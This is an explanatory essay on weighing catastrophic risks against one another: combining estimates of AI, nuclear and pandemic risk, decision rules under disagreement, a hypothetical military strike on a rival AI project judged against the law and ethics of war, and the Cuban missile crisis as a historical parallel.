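The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Shulman and Thornley combine these figures into a 17% risk of at least one of the three, slightly less than their sum of 18%. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%.

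The risks may not be independent, but they are small enough that this cannot change the total much. The total would be 10% if pandemics and nuclear war occurred only in futures that also had an AI catastrophe, and 18% if no two catastrophes ever occurred together. Adding larger risks can give an impossible total, such as 150% for three risks of 50%.

Analysts can add risks safely if they first convert them into hazard rates. In an example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Hazards from independent sources add up in the same way.

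Lowering one extinction risk makes it more worthwhile to lower the others. The next table shows how much eliminating a separate 5% risk of extinction improves humanity's chance of survival.

| Risk of extinction from AI | Gain from eliminating the other risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 points |
| 75% | 1.25 points |
| 99% | 0.05 points |

(The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and refers to a permanent loss of control, rather than extinction, in a full-speed transition to advanced AI.) Somebody who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone can therefore seem careless about other dangers, because they think removing those dangers mostly protects people whom AI would kill anyway.

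A catastrophe that people survive may only postpone another one. Suppose a nuclear war destroys the world's chip factories just before somebody builds superintelligence, which would have had a 10% chance of ending in existential catastrophe. If there is a 2% chance that the survivors never rebuild, there is a 98% chance that they eventually face the AI risk again. If that risk is still 10%, the total existential risk is 2% + 98% × 10%, or 11.8%. The war reduces existential risk only if the rebuilt civilisation can get the AI risk below about 8.2%. It might, if people have become more careful, but the war could also leave them poorer and less willing to cooperate.

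### When two worthwhile projects are too many

Economists usually study one catastrophe at a time and recommend preventing it if the benefit exceeds the cost. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this approach can give the wrong answer when society faces several catastrophes and preventing them is expensive.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at some future date unless society prevents them, and each will halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at the future date. Losses hurt more when people are already poor, so Martin and Pindyck measure welfare as

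−(1 ÷ consumption today + 1 ÷ future consumption)

where a figure closer to zero is better.

| | Consumption today | Future consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Considered alone, each project is worth up to 40% of consumption and costs 35%, so each passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But society does best by preventing only one catastrophe, because paying for the first project leaves people poorer and with less to lose. They would then give up at most a third of their remaining consumption for the second.

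Ranking the projects and working down the list can also fail. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes, one of which has by far the largest benefit from prevention relative to its cost. If society could prevent only one, it should prevent that one, and preventing all three would be better still. But the best plan is to prevent the other two and accept the risk of that one.

In Martin and Pindyck's model, a second danger makes preventing the first more valuable. Society would pay 33% of its consumption to prevent one of these catastrophes if it were the only threat, but 40% if the other were also a threat. The catastrophes in the model leave survivors, whose poverty makes a further loss more painful. A second extinction risk instead makes preventing the first less valuable, because extinction leaves nobody to suffer a second loss. An analyst therefore has to decide whether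 people would survive each catastrophe before judging whether two protective measures are worth more together or separately.

The effect is small when projects are cheap. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about $40 billion a year, well under 1% of American output, which is too little to crowd out other precautions. But a project can also create risks of its own. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a government has two forceful measures available. Each would halve whatever AI risk remained, but would also have a 4% chance of starting an equally severe war. The chance of escaping catastrophe is 90% with neither measure, 91.2% with one and 89.9% with both. A government that assessed each measure separately would approve both and end up worse off than if it did nothing.

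### How far forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its May and June 2026 survey, which asked experts about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

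In September the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models similar questions for *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The table gives the median answers.

| | AI catastrophe by 2050 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow AI progress | 1% | 2% | – |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 2% | 5% | 10% |
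| AI models | 6% | 12.3% | 19% |

The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. The AI models' answers for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%. One model had matched the best human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July, which is a reason to take the models seriously. But nobody can yet check whether skill at forecasting near-term events carries over to events decades away.

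Forecasters disagree much more than medians suggest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to work out why. The concerned group, all experts in the field, predicted a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects, predicted 0.12%.

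Even averaging the two groups' estimates requires choosing a kind of average. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude and is popular for combining forecasts, is about 1.5%. A measure that halved the AI risk would offset a five-point rise in an equally severe risk under the ordinary average, but a rise of less than one point under the geometric mean.

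Estimates of AI risk vary partly because of who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. It also reports that people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

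The definition of catastrophe matters at least as much. *Prioritizing risks from AI* surveyed 272 experts, who estimated that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. It counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. *AI and the Future of National Security*, an Institute for Security and Technology survey of national security professionals, set the minimum at 10 million deaths, and 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause such an event. Both thresholds are far below extinction, so these estimates don't belong in a calculation of extinction risk.

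Forecasts of nuclear war and pandemics are no more consistent. Shulman and Thornley collect estimates from Ord, the forecasting website Metaculus, the researchers Luisa Rodriguez and Martin Hellman, and a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophes.

| Event | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war within 100 years | Ord | 5% |
| Full-scale nuclear war within 100 years | Shulman and Thornley | About 3% |
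| Thermonuclear war before 2070 | Metaculus | 11% |
| Nuclear war between the US and Russia | Rodriguez | 0.38% a year |
| The same, after a crisis like Cuba in 1962 | Hellman | 0.02–0.5% a year |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | Metaculus | 7.6% |
| Engineered pandemic kills at least a billion people by 2100 | 2008 survey | 10% |
| Engineered pandemic causes extinction by 2100 | 2008 survey | 2% |

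Over a century, Rodriguez's rate would add up to about 32%, Hellman's range to between 2% and 39%, and the 0.9% yearly rate of accidental war that Tang and Kemp cite to about 60%. Rodriguez's figure may cover smaller wars than Ord's, which would explain part of the gap. For tyranny, the experts in the 2026 survey considered a much milder outcome than Caplan did. They estimated that if AI progress is rapid, there is roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

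*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that experts' answers change considerably with the wording of a question, and that nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI. In one 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in September 2026. This suggests that many experts underestimated the speed of progress, but a single result cannot show that 30% was a bad forecast, and predicting what AI can do is different from predicting what harm it will cause.

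*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) is more dismissive, and mocks the habit of making up a number because the question is too complicated. But a decision-maker who refuses to give a number still compares the risks implicitly. Anyone who rejects an attack because it carries a 5% risk of war is acting as though the attack would prevent less expected harm than that risk adds. Often the decision-maker mainly needs to know whether the risk is above or below the level at which the two harms balance, and a rough range may be enough to tell.

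### Four rules for deciding without reliable probabilities

A shared example shows how the main decision rules differ. Sceptical experts think a new technology has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and concerned experts think the chance is 20%, much like the two groups in the study of AI risk. A government has three options:

- Do nothing.
- Take a mild measure that removes two-fifths of the technology's risk but has a 0.5% chance of starting an equally severe war.
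- Take a forceful measure that removes three-quarters of the risk but has a 5% chance of starting the war.

The table shows the total risk of catastrophe for each option. "Regret" is how much higher an option's risk is than the best option's, given which experts are right.

| | Sceptics are right | Concerned experts are right | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1% | 20% | 10.1% | 10.3 points |
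| Mild measure | 0.6% | 12.4% | 6.5% | 2.7 points |
| Forceful measure | 5.0% | 9.8% | 7.4% | 4.9 points |

**Expected value** weights each column by how likely it is to be correct. If the government thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right, it should take the mild measure. It should do nothing only if it gives the concerned experts less than about a 6% chance of being right, and take the forceful measure only if it gives them more than about 62%. The mild measure is therefore best across a wide range of probabilities, so the government doesn't need a precise estimate of which group is right.

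Research could still reduce the risk, provided it didn't take too long. If the government could find out which group was right before acting, it would do nothing in one case and use force in the other, and the average risk would be 4.9% instead of 6.5%.

**Maximin** means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Taken literally, it can't rank the options here, because every one could end in catastrophe. A common variant compares each option's highest estimated probability of catastrophe instead. It favours the forceful measure, since 9.8% is lower than 12.4% or 20%. Using this variant in effect means assuming that the most worried experts are right. The result also depends on how the countervailing risk is treated. If the forceful measure might have a 10% chance of starting a war, its worst case would rise to 14.5%, and the variant would favour the mild measure.

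In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi raised a broader objection to maximin, that somebody who followed it would turn down a much better job in another city because the flight there might crash. The rule is easier to defend when nobody can estimate the probabilities and the worst outcome is irreparable. But in trade-offs between catastrophes, both options usually risk an irreparable outcome.

**Precaution** means guarding against a serious danger without waiting for proof. Its strong form forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe until somebody shows that it is safe. In the example, this rules out all three options, including doing nothing. For this reason, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called the strong form paralysing in *Laws of Fear* (2005).

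People often avoid this result by treating one of the options as the natural state of affairs. Precaution then requires the government to do nothing if they see it as the one taking a risk, or to stop the technology's developers if they see the developers as taking it. Sunstein proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate. Under it, the government gives special attention to the worst cases but also counts the costs of precautions and any new catastrophic risks they create. This is more sensible, but the government still has to weigh the two sides.

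**Robustness** means looking for an option that does reasonably well whichever assumptions are correct. One way to apply it is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, which here is the mild measure. Another option is always better once the truth is known, but by at most 2.7 points. A government whose members disagree about which experts to believe might still agree on the mild measure.

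However, robustness does not always favour mild measures. If the forceful measure had only a 1% chance of starting a war, its largest regret would be about 0.9 points, while the mild measure's would be about 6.5. The result also depends on which assumptions analysts include. Force would look better if they added a group of experts who were certain of disaster, and worse if they added a scenario in which force always led to war.

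All four rules need a list of things that might happen, and for AI that list may be badly incomplete. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can name the possible events but cannot give their probabilities. For example, a doctor testing a new drug may know what liver damage looks like but not how often the drug causes it. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue that advanced AI presents a harder problem, because nobody has yet imagined some of the harms it could cause.

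Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed stories of possible disasters and a separate group of insurance specialists estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. The American government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, it described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, including the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction, and asked insurers to estimate their losses.

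This could help a government notice a countervailing risk it would otherwise miss. Detailed stories can also make far-fetched dangers look less likely, because people can examine each step. The probabilities would still be judgements, since insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to check them against.

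## Judging a forceful measure against an AI project

Suppose a government believes that a rival's AI project has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Bombing the project's data centres would remove a fifth of that risk, or 2 percentage points, but would have a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. Under the net-risk test, the strike is worthwhile only if

2% × severity of the AI catastrophe > 5% × severity of the war

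The war would therefore have to be less than 40% as bad as the AI catastrophe.

Suppose again that the war would kill 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people, with a 2% chance that the survivors never rebuild. Judged by deaths alone, the war would be about 63% as bad as extinction, so the strike would fail the test. If only permanent loss counted, the war would be 2% as bad, and the strike would pass easily.

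### What the first calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the government's information is correct and that the project never restarts. It also ignores how other countries would react, and whether something less dangerous would work nearly as well. Suppose that:

- There is a one-in-four chance that the spies are wrong and the project is harmless.
- If the project is dangerous, there is a one-in-three chance that its developers rebuild it in secret and cancel the benefit of the strike.
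- Other countries fear that they will be next and hurry their own projects, which adds 0.2 points of AI risk.
- Delayed retaliation, or an ally joining in, raises the chance of nuclear war from 5% to 8%.
- A milder measure, such as cutting off the project's supply of chips, would remove 0.5 points of AI risk with a 0.5% chance of war.

The table adds these points one at a time.

| What the calculation includes | Fall in AI risk | Rise in war risk | The war must be less than |
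|---|---|---|---|
| First calculation | 2 points | 5 points | 40% as bad |
| Mistaken intelligence | 1.5 points | 5 points | 30% as bad |
| Secret rebuilding | 1 point | 5 points | 20% as bad |
| Other countries racing | 0.8 points | 5 points | 16% as bad |
| Wider retaliation | 0.8 points | 8 points | 10% as bad |
| Comparison with the milder measure | 0.3 points more | 7.5 points more | 4% as bad |

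A government that counted the war as 2% as bad would still choose the strike. But if the milder measure removed 0.7 points instead of 0.5, the limit would fall to about 1.3%, and this government should prefer the milder measure.

Some omissions favour the strike. The spies might have understated the danger, or a successful attack might discourage other projects. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theory model of the choice between racing and pausing, uses a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of experts. With that figure, removing a fifth of the risk would be a benefit of 3 percentage points, and the limit in the first row would rise to 60%.

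The chance of secret rebuilding is especially important because developers can copy a trained model to another site before an attack. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* describes the rule of thumb behind proposals for sabotage as "If you blow something up, it stops working." This is true of a dam, but a copied model would still work after the original site was destroyed.

The 5% estimate for the chance of war could also be too low. Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders might miscalculate in a crisis if they had to decide quickly while coping with huge streams of AI-generated data.

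The government should also ask what kind of AI catastrophe it is preventing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a model that treats domination by a rival as being as bad as nuclear war or an AI takeover, but concedes that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. If half of the 2 points came from the risk of domination, and domination were half as bad as extinction, the strike would be worth only 1.5 points.

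### Milder measures

Whether a milder measure can work depends partly on what the rival wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither has much reason to trust the other's promise to hold back. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is closer to a "trust dilemma", in which both sides would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Mutual restraint and racing are then both stable outcomes, and each side will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will. A threat to bomb the rival could easily destroy that confidence.

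*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also describes situations in which both countries prefer a joint pause but each fears the other will cheat. In its model, if the risk of catastrophe is high enough, pausing best serves a country's own interests. The temptation to cut corners is greatest when the race is close.

A country that leads in AI could also reduce its risk of being attacked. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States try to convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to dominate them. Even a little more confidence in this might be enough to keep them from starting a war. Like the resilience that some RAND researchers favour, this reassurance would address only the fear of domination.

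### The unilateralist's curse

Even if most governments judged a strike correctly, one mistaken government could carry it out. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse this problem. If each of N states has an independent probability p of wrongly favouring a strike, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

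The table shows the result when p is 5%.

| States able to attack | Chance that at least one wrongly favours a strike |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

The states in this example may all want what is best for the world, and they may be as likely to err toward caution as toward boldness. But the decision falls to whichever state has the highest opinion of the strike. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

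One of the paper's examples is the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

The 40% figure depends on the states making independent mistakes. If all ten relied on the same satellite images and always reached the same conclusion, the chance would stay at 5%. Fear of retaliation would also stop some governments that favoured a strike from launching one. The curse applies equally to building superintelligence. If ten developers could build it, the one most optimistic about its safety might go ahead even if the other nine decided to wait. The curse is therefore also an argument for international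 limits on AI projects.

### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone. They suggest several ways to follow it.

The states could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But governments guard their intelligence sources, and they may still disagree after seeing the same facts.

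A state could instead correct its own judgement without talking to anyone. It would assume that it was the most enthusiastic of all those able to attack, and ask whether the strike still looked worthwhile. One of the paper's examples measures an action's value in units of the typical error in estimating it. If a state is the only one able to act, it should go ahead when its estimate is above zero. With two states, the estimate should be above 0.54, and with four it should be above 1. People rarely reason this precisely, and a government may not know how many others could attack.

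The third approach is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group could follow existing laws or hold a majority vote. If ten states voted and each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a majority would wrongly approve a strike less than once in 300,000 votes. States that could not communicate could each guess how such a vote would go.

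A vote raises the question of who should take part. If only states capable of a strike could vote, the result might favour force, because some of the excluded states would have chosen not to build the necessary weapons. A state might also vote while planning to ignore the result.

Requiring unanimous permission creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken state can block a good decision. If each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had an independent 5% chance of wrongly vetoing a justified strike, the chance of a mistaken veto would be about 23%. A majority vote is better protected against both errors, but powerful countries would be unlikely to accept a majority decision when their survival is at stake.

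*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have often done great good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have benefited humanity overall, perhaps because people were usually too deferential, though successes may also be easier to remember than failures.

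These examples do little to support a strike. Petrov's decision made a nuclear war less likely, and the essay itself says that sharing weapons technology calls for special caution. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) points out that institutions such as courts and drug regulators already catch many individual mistakes. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI falls into all three categories.

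### What international law allows

The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions: the target state consents, the Security Council authorises force, or a state is defending itself against an armed attack that is under way or imminent. They think China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States.

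They also think the United States could sometimes lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to train its AI, because this would usually not count as a use of force. Doing so might still be illegal if the aim were to coerce China. The law therefore permits covert sabotage in more cases than bombing, although a lawful operation could still provoke retaliation.

The usual test of imminence comes from a raid in 1837. Canadian militia under British authority crossed the Niagara River, burned the American steamer *Caroline*, which had been supplying rebels in Canada, and set it adrift above Niagara Falls. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and show that the raiders had done nothing excessive. The Squire Law Library's *A Return to the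 Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (2017) quotes his letter.

People have often cited the *Caroline* case to support striking first, including before the 2003 invasion of Iraq (History News Network). But Waxman (2018), in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, agrees with the legal scholar Craig Forcese that the raid was not really anticipatory, because the rebels had already occupied Canadian territory and shelled the mainland. Even this small raid could have led to war. In 1841 the American general Winfield Scott put the chance at 50%, though Forcese thinks he may have greatly overestimated it.

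Using force against an AI project that might produce superintelligence in a few years would fail Webster's test, because other countries would have time to deliberate and could try other means. The best reply is that if they wait until an attack is imminent, it may be too late for anyone to stop it. Waxman also thinks lawyers need not read Webster's words as a rigid rule. Article XII of the draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book takes this approach, citing the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and the speed and scale of the threat.

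Countries that signed such a treaty might be said to have consented to force in advance, but the treaty could not take away the rights of countries that refused to sign. Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements often leave the threat of force unstated. They prefer to write it down, to make the threat clearer and to limit how members may use it.

### The moral case on each side

The just-war tradition, a body of moral thought about when people may fight, is much more favourable to stopping an attack in progress than to preventing one that might come later. The engineers and guards at a data centre have not attacked anyone, and a preventive strike would kill them for something their employer might do in the future. A general right to strike first out of fear would also be self-defeating, because if one country could attack a rival it feared, the rival would have good reason to fear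 that country and could claim the same right. Force is also hardly a last resort while a government still has time to negotiate.

The case for a strike is that the developers are already putting other people's lives at risk. Nobody asked the world's 8 billion people whether they would accept a 10% chance of extinction, and stopping someone from imposing that risk is closer to defence than aggression. The usual rule that a government should wait until it is attacked also assumes that the victim will survive and be able to respond, which humanity could not do after extinction. If a strike were certain to save everyone and would kill only a hundred people, very few would insist that the government do nothing.

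But a strike that could start a nuclear war also risks other people's lives, including in countries that have no AI project. In the first calculation, the strike lowers an average person's risk of death from AI by 2 percentage points. If the war would kill five people in eight, it raises their risk of death from war by about 3.1 points. Somebody in a neutral country who accepted all the government's estimates would therefore still have good reason to oppose the strike. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility that everyone affected by an action should have a vote. By these figures, people who cared only about their own survival would vote against this strike.

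Many philosophers accept that moral limits can give way when the stakes are high enough, and a threat of extinction seems to qualify if anything does. But the size of the threat alone cannot justify an attack, because a nuclear war would also do enormous harm. The government that wanted to attack would also be the one estimating the threat. If a leader's prediction of disaster were enough to lift every moral limit, those limits would do little to restrain governments.

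An exception is most convincing when the danger is very likely, outsiders can check the evidence, and the strike would probably work. The hypothetical project has only a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the strike would remove only a fifth of that risk. This seems a weak case for an exception, especially if the government has not yet tried anything milder.

### Kennedy's choice in October 1962

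President Kennedy faced a real decision of this kind after an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The missiles could reach American cities, but any attempt to remove them might start a nuclear war. On 20 October 1962 his advisers presented two main plans, a naval blockade and an air strike. The table gives some of their arguments, from the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962).

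| | Blockade | Air strike |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles already in Cuba | They would stay, and more would become ready to fire | At best, two-thirds destroyed |
| Soviet deaths | None expected at first | Several thousand |
| Likely next step | Negotiations, with a strike still possible | An American invasion |
| Main drawback | It would be slow and might look weak | The Soviet response could lead to general war |

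General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued for an air strike, saying this was the last chance to destroy the missiles before the Soviets camouflaged them. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, feared that a strike would make the United States lose control of events. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said a surprise attack had no support in law or morality. He thought a treaty among American states did give the blockade a legal basis, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962).

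The president was also worried about Berlin. He had told the Joint Chiefs that attacking Cuba would give the Soviets "a clear line to take Berlin", History News Network reports.

The next day's discussion showed how little a strike might achieve. American officials assumed that there were about 48 missiles in Cuba but had located only about 30. According to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), Taylor said the best he could offer was to destroy 90% of the known ones. That would have left about 21 of the 48. A warning beforehand would have made the attack less like Pearl Harbor, a comparison that troubled Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother. But according to McCone's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* (1962), McNamara and Taylor said a warning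 might prompt the Soviets to move the missiles to unknown places.

Kennedy chose the blockade, which would keep out new missiles without killing anyone at the start. It gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down, and Kennedy could still order a strike if the blockade failed. A ban on selling chips to an AI project would have similar advantages, but it would leave the project with the chips it already had, just as the blockade left the missiles already in Cuba.

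Having time to think may have decided the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison writes that Robert Kennedy had no doubt his brother would have chosen an air strike if forced to decide within 48 hours. Robert Kennedy also thought that if any one of six advisers had been president, "the world might have been blown up".

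### What the advisers did not know

McNamara told the meeting on 20 October that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba. There were almost 43,000, according to the National Security Archive (2013). They had 98 nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, none of which American intelligence detected. American planners assumed that the long-range missiles had warheads but dismissed the possibility of warheads for the short-range weapons.

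Local Soviet commanders were able to use these weapons, though historians disagree about whether they had permission. On 27 October Moscow forbade them to fire without its approval, which suggests it feared they might. The National Security Archive concludes that the commanders would very probably have used nuclear weapons against an American landing.

On the same afternoon, the Joint Chiefs recommended that Kennedy attack within 36 hours. Time reports that they planned 1,080 flights on the first day, followed by an invasion. The Pentagon expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days of an invasion, even if no nuclear weapons were used, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2012).

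The blockade was dangerous too. Sherwin (2012), in *One Step from Nuclear War*, recounts how the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's captain thought he was under attack and, by Sherwin's account, came within seconds of firing the torpedo. Sherwin concludes that luck made up for a lack of good information and judgement.

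The crisis ended with a bargain in which Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles and Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba. Kennedy's brother also warned privately that the United States would remove the missiles itself if the Soviets did not, and secretly offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey within six months. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, had suggested early on that missile bases should be negotiable.

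It is less clear whether Kennedy was right to risk war at all. He put the chance of war at "between 1 in 3 and even", according to Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*. McNamara thought the missiles did not change the strategic balance at all. If both were right, the blockade seems to fail the net-risk test. It would pass only if leaving the missiles in place would have added at least 33 percentage points to the chance of an equally bad war.

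Kennedy might have lowered the risk by approaching Khrushchev secretly before announcing the blockade. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* notes that Kennedy implied secret diplomacy would not have been enough. Some historians think the danger was much smaller than he believed. The American Scholar's *Nuclear Folly*, a review of two books on the crisis, describes Theodore Voorhees's argument that there was never much danger of a nuclear war. Voorhees may be right about what the two leaders wanted, but neither controlled what the submarine captain did.
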